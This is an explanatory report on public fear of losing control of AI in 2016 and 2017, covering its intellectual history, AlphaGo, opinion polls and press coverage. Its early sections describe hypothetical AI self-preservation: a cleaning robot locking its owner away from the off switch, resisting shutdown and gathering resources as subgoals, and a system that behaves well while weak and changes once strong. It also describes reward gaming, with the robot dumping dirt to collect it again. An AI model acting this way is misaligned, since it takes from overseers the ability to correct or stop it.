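# Public fear of losing control of artificial intelligence in 2016 and 2017, and how industry responded

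## What did people fear, and where had the fear come from by 2016?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that sense, learn, reason and make decisions automatically. In 2016 and 2017 the old worry that people might lose control of such machines spread from novels, philosophy books and specialist workshops to opinion polls, newspapers and government reports. In the same years rival technology companies jointly founded the Partnership on AI, their researchers published technical papers on keeping AI systems under control, and their leaders signed statements of principle. Whether these steps answered the worry depends partly on what people feared, and they feared several quite different things.

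The AI systems in use in 2016 were narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task, such as playing chess or turning speech into text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) describes a superintelligence as a system more effective than humans at pursuing virtually every goal. Much of the progress that made these ideas seem less remote came from deep learning, in which engineers train a many-layered network of simple arithmetic units on large amounts of data. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives good answers, so nobody writes the rules by hand, and often nobody can work out afterwards what they are. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system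 whose actions matter.

### Why a machine might resist correction

A robot vacuum cleaner shows how the trouble could start. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) takes the example from a standard textbook that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote. The designers tell the machine to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because the machine can also empty its container, it scores best by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The fault lies with the designers, who asked for dirt to be collected when they wanted a clean floor.

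The owner of a real vacuum cleaner can switch it off. Suppose the machine could predict this, and that its only measure of success was how much dirt it collected. At ten units an hour with eight hours left, it would collect 80 units if left running and 10 if the owner switched it off after the first hour. Keeping the owner away from the switch would therefore gain it 70 units, and if locking the door meant losing fewer than that, the machine would score higher by locking it. This could happen even if the machine were not conscious, did not dislike its owner and had no instinct to survive.

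Russell and colleagues argue more generally that avoiding shutdown is a natural subgoal for a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task, and so is gathering resources, since both help with almost any task. They credit the argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and they call a system that lacks this tendency "corrigible". The argument applies only if the system plans ahead, represents its own off switch, has some means of protecting it, and has a goal that gives no weight to what the owner wants now. In 2015 the argument had little experimental support, and Russell and colleagues listed tests on simple systems that display these subgoals as future work.

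### Four fears under one name

Autonomous weapons raise a different problem from loss of control, because an armed drone that picks its own targets may do exactly what its commander intends. The danger lies in the commander, or in how cheap and easy war becomes. In the summer of 2015, the Future of Life Institute (2015), a Boston nonprofit set up the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Thousands of people signed it. The two fears overlap in one respect, since a weapon that acts faster than its operators can follow is also hard to stop.

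People who feared for their jobs imagined a machine that works as its buyers hope, but harms the workers it replaces and worsens the distribution of income.

Another fear was of unfair automated decisions. A program that learns from past records to score loan applicants or criminal defendants can repeat whatever prejudice the records contain. Its owners could switch it off at any time, but they may see no reason to. The texts that shaped the debate before 2016 hardly mention this fear. Russell and colleagues gave separate headings to liability, weapons, privacy and the ethics of self-driving cars, but mentioned race, class and gender only when discussing who might lose most from automation.

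Some writers kept the fears apart. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published in The Independent in May 2014, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek put autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term and uncontrollable machines further off. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Others mixed the fears together. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, from December 2014, moved within a few lines from human extinction to the destruction of millions of jobs. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* reports that the dangers Hawking named at the opening of a new research centre in October 2016 included powerful autonomous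 weapons and new ways for the few to oppress the many, neither of which requires a machine to escape human control. So when a person in these years told a pollster that AI was dangerous, or a company promised to develop it responsibly, they could have had any of these four fears in mind.

### From Wiener to Bostrom

The fear of losing control is the oldest of the four in the scientific literature, or close to it. Norbert Wiener described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the journal *Science*. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He began the paper by disputing the comfortable belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy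 by studying the games it had played. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener's main concern was speed. He granted that people might always be able to understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but this could happen long after the damage was done, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even with perfect brakes. With a fast enough machine, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also warned about badly chosen goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner found out. A machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles could win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

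In Wiener's version, unlike the later ones, the machines don't resist anyone; their operators act too late. The machines also need only be quicker than people at the task, not cleverer. His version is therefore easier to believe, and it requires no prediction about superintelligence.

The idea of superintelligence came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good was hardly an alarmist, since the paper opened by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion", which later writers called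 the singularity, would leave human intelligence far behind. The explosion is the weak step in the argument, because being able to design a better machine does not determine how much better it will be, how fast it will come, or whether each improvement will be harder than the last. Good added that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The whole worry lies in that proviso, which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes but History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* omits. Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose murderous computer HAL 9000 probably did more than his paper to fix the idea in the public mind.

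AI researchers were mostly unimpressed. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a research manager at Microsoft and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, who conferred for some months and then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and researchers in the field openly called its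 progress disappointing. The group examining these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, to minimise surprises.

Five years later, the mood in much of the field had changed. The computer scientist Bart Selman, who had chaired the panel with Horvitz, gave the reasons in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. The main one was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of trying. Earlier planning and reasoning programs had needed people to supply a description of the world, and now a neural network could supply it. The core ideas behind these networks dated from the 1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman noted that the field had not predicted the advance.

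Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the middle of this change, in 2014. Bostrom took Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and asked what goals such a machine would have. He argued that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so nobody should assume a superintelligence would be kind. A machine with the wrong goal might also behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong. If that is right, testing a system while it is weak proves little, and people have to solve the control problem before the system becomes strong. The result could be an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody knew how soon such a machine might arrive, but Pueyo cites a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013 whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. Pueyo also objects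 that Bostrom and those who followed him treated a hostile superintelligence as a technical failure, a goal wrongly programmed, and gave little thought to the economic system that would choose the goals.

### Famous names, an open letter and ten million dollars

Most people heard about all this from celebrities. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) reports that he told an audience at MIT on 24 October that AI might be the biggest existential threat to humanity. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a post by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies such risks, gives his remarks at more length, including his growing inclination towards "some regulatory oversight", national and perhaps international. In remarks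 that appear in The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, he said HAL 9000 would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible.

In December 2014, the BBC asked Hawking about the new software that helped him speak. He answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself at an ever faster rate. This was Good's argument from 1965, and neither Hawking nor Musk offered new evidence for it. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, a chatbot developer who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time".

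AI researchers joined in a month later. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter is mild. It recommends research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and states that they must do what people want them to do, but it does not mention superintelligence or extinction. The accompanying research agenda discusses both. In it, Russell and colleagues compare safety research to home insurance, which people buy without believing that their house will burn down. They argue that spending a modest sum on the research makes sense if the chance of very capable AI is not negligible. They also recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Their argument supports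 funding research, but it does not show that disaster is likely, and they did not claim that it did.

More than 8,000 people had signed the letter by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, and senior researchers from Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Every company that would found the Partnership on AI twenty months later is represented except Amazon. At least eight of the 25 members of the Asilomar panel are also on the list. Their signatures don't show that they had changed their minds, because the letter asked for research, as the panel had in 2009.

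Musk, at any rate, took the signatures as a reason to act. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, reported the gift on 15 January with his explanation that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them. By July the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Of that sum $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, and nearly all the rest from Musk. Three projects were to develop ways for machines to learn what people prefer by watching them, and another dealt with the goals of superintelligent systems. But the programme also paid for a study of AI's economic effects, and the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil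 AI* mentions $136,000 for work on keeping weapons under human control and $1.5 million for a research centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge. The money that Musk's fear of runaway machines had released was already going to the other fears as well. (In December 2015 he also helped to found OpenAI, a research laboratory.)

In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a century-long study of AI's effects on society. His framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), listed "loss of control of AI systems" as a topic beside economics, warfare and criminal uses. He wrote that worries about it called for study and dialogue, and that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". He also asked how anxiety about losing control might slow or shut down valuable AI research. So two years before the Partnership on AI, a senior figure at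 one of its future founders was treating the fear as a problem in its own right, whether or not it was justified.

### AlphaGo

Then a computer won at Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. Nothing is hidden and chance plays no part, so in principle a computer could follow every possible line of play to its end and pick the best move. A game with *b* legal moves at each turn and *d* turns has roughly *b*<sup>*d*</sup> such lines. That is about 10<sup>123</sup> for chess, taking *b* as 35 and *d* as 80, and about 10<sup>360</sup> for Go, taking *b* as 250 and *d* as 150.

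No computer can search either number. Chess programs manage by looking some way ahead and then counting the pieces, which gives a fair idea of who is winning. In Go, a stone's value depends on other stones far across the board, and nobody had found a comparable way of counting. The best programs judged a position by playing many random games from it to the end and seeing who won more often. In January 2016, Google's *AlphaGo* still described computers as playing Go only as well as amateurs.

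DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, used deep learning to cut both *b* and *d*. Engineers first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players. They then had versions of the network play one another and improved them by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, in this case for winning. A second network learned from these games to estimate which side would win, given only the position. During a match the program searched ahead as its predecessors had, but it concentrated on the few moves that looked promising and could evaluate a position long before the game was over. It won 99.8 per cent of its games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil.

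Experts had expected this to take longer. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told *Wired* that a computer might beat a top player without a head start in "maybe ten years", though he said he did not like making predictions. Oremus (2016), in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, compared that magazine article with the news of January 2016, less than two years later, and found the comparison a little terrifying. Fan Hui was still far from the best player in the world. Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had been at the top for a decade, said in a statement that he was confident of winning "at least this time", as the news agency AFP reported in *Game over?* (2016). AlphaGo beat him four games to one in Seoul in March 2016.

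For people already worried about AI, the timing of the win mattered more than the game itself. Coulom knew the subject as well as anybody, yet the win came about eight years sooner than he had predicted, an error in the direction that leaves less time to prepare. People who thought work on control could wait because human-level AI was decades away were relying on the same kind of forecast, about a much vaguer target. AlphaGo also resembled Wiener's checkers program. None of the people who built it could have beaten it, and in the second game it played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake.

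Still, Go is about as different from the vacuum cleaner's task as a task can be. The rules define winning exactly, so the designers could not ask for the wrong thing. AlphaGo could only place a stone or resign, and its operators could have switched it off at any time. Lee's defeat was good evidence that the field was moving faster than its experts thought, but it showed almost nothing about whether people would be able to control the systems the field produced.

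## How worried was the public?

The American polling company Morning Consult ran probably the most wide-ranging poll on AI in these two years, about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *What Americans Are Most Worried About When It Comes to Robots* reports that the company surveyed 2,200 adults between 30 March and 1 April 2017. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge* (Scherer, 2017) reviews the answers to the poll's 39 questions about AI. Half of the respondents agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31 per cent disagreed. Seventy-one per cent supported national regulation of AI, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

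The same people gave other answers that sound much calmer. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) records that 51 per cent of them supported AI research and 32 per cent opposed it. Slightly more called AI safe (41 per cent) than unsafe (38 per cent). No published table shows how many people gave each combination of answers, but subtraction gives a minimum. If 50 people in every 100 agreed that AI was the greatest threat to humanity's existence and only 38 called it unsafe, at least 12 agreed with the statement without calling AI unsafe. At least 18 agreed with it and did not oppose AI research. Some of those 18 may have wanted research because of the danger, as many signatories of the 2015 open letter did, but it is harder to see how the 12 could have reconciled their answers.

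### Why the polls disagree

Other pollsters asked about a threat to humanity and got lower figures. Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults in the spring of 2015 and asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Forty-four per cent were worried (16 per cent very and 28 per cent somewhat), and 55 per cent were not too worried or not worried at all. In May 2018, the think tank Brookings (2018) asked 1,535 American internet users whether AI was a threat to human beings or no threat. Thirty-two per cent said it was a threat, 24 per cent said it was not, and 44 per cent did not know or did not answer.

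The earliest figure, which is also the lowest, comes from December 2014, just after Hawking warned that AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead…* reported that 27 per cent of Americans thought it probably would and 50 per cent thought it probably would not.

| Poll | What people judged | Saw a threat | Did not | No view | Saw a threat, among those with a view |
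|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2014 | Whether AI would probably end humanity | 27% | 50% | 23% | 35% |
| Monmouth University, spring 2015 | How worried they were about a threat to human existence | 44% | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Morning Consult's poll in Scherer, spring 2017 | Whether AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% | 31% | 19% | 62% |
| Brookings, May 2018 | Whether AI is a threat to human beings or no threat | 32% | 24% | 44% | 57% |

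The last column shows how much the "don't know" option matters. Brookings's online form included that option, and 44 per cent chose it or skipped the question. Monmouth University recorded "don't know" only when respondents volunteered it, and 1 per cent did. Among people with a view, 57 per cent saw a threat in 2018, not far below 62 per cent the year before. This correction is rough because nobody can tell how the undecided would have answered if an interviewer had pressed them.

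The 2015 figure stays at 44 per cent, so something else must explain why the 2017 figure is higher. The most likely explanation is the wording. Anyone who believes that AI is the greatest threat to humanity must also believe that it could be a threat, but plenty of people might worry about AI and still think nuclear war more dangerous. If people had taken the 2017 statement literally, fewer should have agreed with it than expressed worry in 2015, but more did. Survey researchers have long known that some people will agree with almost any statement a pollster gives them, especially on a subject they have not thought about, a tendency they call acquiescence. It is less of a problem when people answer on a scale from "very worried" to "not at all worried".

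The order of the questions may have added to the effect. Scherer lists the statement about the greatest threat after several others, including one that robots can cause mass unemployment and one that machines may become smart enough to control humans. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just read two reasons to agree. But the polls were two years apart, and one was by telephone and the other online, so the wording may not account for the whole gap.

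British surveys suggest that few people would have agreed with the statement if they had taken it literally. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports a survey for the British Science Association in which 36 per cent thought AI posed a threat to the long-term survival of humanity. The pollster was YouGov, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016). In the same year YouGov also asked Britons to pick up to three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, and only 5 per cent picked robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence…* (2023). Anybody who thought AI the greatest threat would surely have picked it as one of the three. Americans may have been more alarmed than Britons, but a tenfold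 difference is implausible.

Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier American work that asked people for a probability instead. The median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15 per cent, while the most common answer was about 1 per cent. When views differ this much, the result of a yes-or-no poll depends heavily on the threshold the question sets.

Some pollsters used alarming wording in their questions. International Business Times' *Rise of the Terminator?* reported in April 2017 that 62 per cent of 2,000 British adults thought killer robots likely or very likely. That figure is of no use as a measure of fear, because the question first reminded respondents of films and television series in which intelligent robots malfunction and kill people, and then asked how far away that technology was.

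### What people knew about AI

Many respondents were judging something they had barely heard of. In the 2017 poll, 21 per cent had seen, read or heard nothing about AI and 27 per cent not much. Another American poll that autumn, by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, found that more than half knew little or nothing about it. In 2015 three in ten Americans had not heard the term. Such people have to rely on the pollster's definition, and Monmouth University told them that AI was "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves", which is closer to the fictional HAL 9000 than to the software of 2015.

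The 2015 figures only partly support the idea that ignorance produced the fear. Of the people with no more than a high-school education, 54 per cent were worried about humanity's existence, against 28 per cent of college graduates. But how much people had heard about recent AI made almost no difference: 44 per cent of those who had heard a lot were worried, and 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing. Following the news about AI therefore doesn't seem to be what made graduates calmer. The education gap also casts some doubt on the 2018 figure of 32 per cent, because Brookings adjusted its sample to match the online population by gender, age and region, but not by education.

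### Jobs or loss of control?

None of the questions about humanity's existence mentioned how AI would threaten it, so a respondent thinking only of armed drones could have answered yes. CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), a telephone poll of 1,021 Americans in February 2016, included the question closest to loss of control. Sixty-eight per cent thought it a good idea for every device with AI to have an "off button", and another 15 per cent thought the button pointless because the devices would just turn themselves back on. The poll was rather playful, offering Stephen Hawking's house as a refuge from a robot army, so the 15 per cent is weak evidence of real worry. The poll also asked whether human or artificial intelligence was the greater threat to humanity, and two in three chose human intelligence.

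More people expected AI to eliminate jobs than expected it to threaten humanity. In 2015, 72 per cent of Americans thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. In the British Science Association's survey, 60 per cent expected fewer jobs within ten years, and 36 per cent saw a threat to humanity's survival. In a 2017 mail survey of 3,297 Americans by Gallup and Northeastern University, 73 per cent thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, according to AI Impacts. But 76 per cent of the sample expected AI to fundamentally change how people work and live within ten years, and about three-quarters of those expected the change to be positive. So many people must have expected job losses without being very frightened of AI.

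When pollsters asked how people felt about each prospect, loss of control came much closer to job losses as a concern, and in one case overtook them. Respondents in the 2017 poll said whether various statements made them more or less likely to support AI research. The possibility of machines controlling humans made 57 per cent less likely to support it and 22 per cent more likely. For mass unemployment the figures were 51 and 31 per cent. Morning Consult nevertheless concluded that Americans feared the abstract threat of AI outpacing humans less than they feared things like robot surgeons. It had found that 69 per cent would not be comfortable with AI performing surgery. But people can be uncomfortable with a robot surgeon because robots are not yet good at surgery, so this doesn't measure the same thing as fear of being controlled by machines.

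The fairest comparison between fear of being replaced by machines and fear of being overpowered by them comes from *Scary Robots*, a British study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, because the same people rated both on the same scale. A market research firm surveyed 1,078 adults online for the BBC. Those who had heard of AI scored eight short predictions from 1, for concerned, to 10, for excited. Of these, 51 per cent gave a score of 1 to 3 to the prediction that AI might make people over-reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising, and 45 per cent did so for the prediction that computers might become more powerful than people. The real gap may be even smaller, since the prediction about replacement covered friendships as well as work, which the researchers regretted as an oversight. The two fears differed most in timing. Depending on age group, 33 to 40 per cent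 expected replacement to affect them in their lifetime, but only 20 to 23 per cent expected more powerful computers to do so.

In a 2018 Brookings survey, 49 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce privacy, 38 per cent expected it to reduce jobs and 32 per cent called it a threat to human beings. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults in June 2018 to judge 13 problems that AI might cause. Respondents gave the highest priority to surveillance, fake content online, cyber attacks and data privacy. They gave lower priority to critical failures of AI systems and to value alignment, which means giving a machine goals that match what people want, although researchers worried about loss of control considered alignment the central problem.

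Respondents were gloomier when Zhang and Dafoe asked about a much more capable machine. Their chapter *High-level machine intelligence* defines this as a machine that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Thirty-four per cent expected such machines to harm humanity on balance, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Twenty-six per cent expected a good outcome and 18 per cent didn't know. The median respondent saw a 54 per cent chance that such machines would exist by 2028, while AI researchers expected them much later. If the 12 per cent chose their answer because they thought extinction likely enough, the group with a definite and severe fear was much smaller than the 50 per cent of 2017, but not negligible.

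People worried more about losing jobs to AI than about losing control of it, mainly because they thought job losses were more likely and would come sooner. The idea of machines in charge disturbed almost as many people as the idea of losing jobs did.

### How much did it matter to people?

Neither fear seems to have been urgent. In 2016 only 27 per cent of Britons wanted their government to make contingency plans for dangers from robots or AI, according to YouGov. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2017) of 5 April asked American voters to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and the top answer was health care, with 12 per cent. A worry had to be on someone's mind already to appear in the answers, which is a much stricter test than agreeing with a statement about AI, as people were asked to do in the same week.

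Support for regulation was also widespread but often not strong. In 2017, 71 per cent wanted national rules but only 37 per cent supported them strongly, which Scherer thought too few to make AI a campaign issue. When Brookings asked a year later whether government should regulate AI, 42 per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and 41 per cent gave no opinion. An official European survey of 2017, Special Eurobarometer 460, asked whether robots and AI "require careful management", and Zhang and Dafoe report that 88 per cent of respondents in the European Union agreed. They repeated the question in the United States, where 82 per cent agreed, with no detectable difference when the statement mentioned only AI or only robots. But people would presumably say the same about cars, medicines and electricity. Most Europeans viewed AI positively, including 67 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women.

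People who wanted rules for AI did not necessarily trust governments to write them. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had more confidence in technology companies, except Facebook, to manage AI than in the federal government. They placed the Partnership on AI, then less than two years old, in the same middle group as most of the companies. In Britain, about 62 per cent of the people Cave and colleagues surveyed did not feel able to influence how AI developed, and one wrote that "politicians and business never listen".

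The companies therefore faced little immediate pressure. Scherer expected them to have at least a few years to set up their own rules before governments stepped in, though he warned that a book, a documentary or a news story could end that period quickly. The 50 per cent figure appeared in April 2017, more than six months after the Partnership on AI was announced, so it can't have prompted the founders. In the earlier polls in the table and the British poll of March 2016, between 27 and 44 per cent of respondents saw a threat to humanity. If public opinion influenced the companies in 2016, they were responding to a sizeable minority or guessing how opinion would change.

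### Compared with 2025 and 2026

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that pollsters have seldom repeated their questions about AI over many years. The cleanest comparison ends in January 2023, when Monmouth University (2023) repeated its 2015 questions word for word in a telephone poll of 805 Americans. The share worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence had risen from 44 to 55 per cent, while the share expecting harm to jobs and the economy had barely changed, from 72 to 73 per cent.

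In June 2025, YouGov (2025) asked a question close to Monmouth's and found 43 per cent of Americans very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, up from 37 per cent in March. This is almost exactly the 2015 level, but YouGov's respondents came from an online panel, so it would be rash to conclude that the rise up to 2023 had reversed. Answers to the question that lists possible causes of extinction are easier to compare over time. The share of Britons who picked robots or AI rose from 5 per cent in 2016 to 17 per cent in 2023. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16 per cent of Americans picked them from the same kind of list, but this report has no American figure from 2016 to compare that with.

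The best-known result of 2026 has no counterpart from 2017. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. The question measured what people wanted from government, and they could rate every aim on the list as highly important, so the difference between the eight in ten and the 50 per cent does not show that fear rose by 30 points.

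People still readily agree with the fear, but most rank it low among their concerns, even though far more capable systems are now in everyday use. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

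## What did the press report, and did it spread alarm?

Few of the people who answered these polls worked with AI, so most of what they knew must have come from films, other people and the news. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) measured how The New York Times had covered AI over thirty years. It was first released in September 2016, the month the Partnership on AI began, and drew on more than 3 million articles, everything the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016. Horvitz is the Microsoft manager who had convened the AAAI panel and founded Stanford's century-long study, so some of the coverage he measured concerned his own work.

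### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz first searched for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found a little over 8,000. They used paragraphs because a single sentence often lacks context, and people labelling a whole article tend to miss the relevant passage. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then read each paragraph. The workers rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, both on five-point scales, and ticked any of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was loss of control, with Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, given as an example.

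Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's AI articles that expressed fear of losing control. They counted an article if at least one of its paragraphs had that label.

Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years, and fear of job losses also rose sharply. Growth in coverage multiplies the effect of a growing share. If a newspaper doubles its AI articles and triples the share that mention loss of control, a regular reader sees six times as many articles that mention it, even if most of the coverage is still optimistic.

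The tripling is less certain than it sounds. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, so a handful of articles in the 1980s could change the ratio substantially. A single worker's vote was also enough for a label. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that 81 per cent of the labels were right. Requiring two votes removed all the errors but also lost 41 per cent of the correct labels, which was too many when there were so few to begin with. If the labels for loss of control were equally reliable, about 44 of the 231 were wrong. The error rate may have been higher, because loss of control is a vaguer idea than military use. Such errors would not produce a rising trend by themselves, but they could if later articles contained more paragraphs about AI, since each paragraph is another chance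 for a wrong label.

A mention need not be alarming, either. One example Fast and Horvitz quote is a 2009 article about computer scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by progress in AI and were debating whether to limit research. The scientists were Horvitz's panel, and most of them doubted the danger.

To see whether the trend held outside one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Fear of losing control became more common there too, so the rise is unlikely to have come only from one paper's editorial choices. But Reddit users also read the news, so the result doesn't show whether journalists shaped their readers' concerns or reflected them. The newspaper data also stop in May 2016, before most of the events covered in this report.

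### Business news, mostly

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) extended the count to September 2018 and added four other American papers, though The New York Times still supplied well over half of the articles. The study sampled 399 of 2,485 articles. Business and the economy was the main topic of 35 per cent of the sample, and of about 42 per cent of the articles from 2016 and 2017. A threat from AI was the main topic of 34 of the 399 articles, or 9 per cent.

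Fifty-three per cent of the articles mentioned some benefit and 48 per cent some risk, a much closer balance than Fast and Horvitz had found. The two teams measured different things, because a journalist can mention a risk and still be hopeful about the future. The risks mentioned most often were job losses, threats to privacy and the technology's shortcomings, the last a worry nearly opposite to the fear of a machine too powerful to control. Journalists described these risks in some detail but were vague about runaway machines or threats to human existence.

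British coverage was similar. The Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) summarises a study of eight months of reporting in six news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, including running shoes and sex robots. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company wanted to solve.

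Frightening stories were still common. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis on three newspapers and a cable news network, found that most stories were positive, but that "runaway science", the story of Frankenstein's monster, was one of the two most common ways of presenting AI. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (2022) found that coverage grew more critical over time. In the American sample, much of that change came after 2017 and concerned ethics, which was a topic in 8 per cent of articles in 2017 and 27 per cent in 2018. Opgenhaffen, who studied The New York Times and The Washington Post up to 2020, still found more optimism than pessimism.

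Averages like these could hide a few stories that reached far more people than the rest. Three from 2016 and 2017 became famous.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, about a week after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Tay was a chatbot that imitated a good-natured young American woman. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, 40 million people in China were already using a similar Microsoft bot, XiaoIce, and the company hoped to repeat XiaoIce's success with Americans aged 18 to 24.

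Within hours Tay was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. This was partly because users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they typed, according to the technology site Neowin, and some of the resulting posts then spread without the conversation that had produced them. But Tay also generated offensive posts of its own. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. BBC's *Tay* reports that the company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, also admitted a "critical oversight" in failing to foresee the attack, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016).

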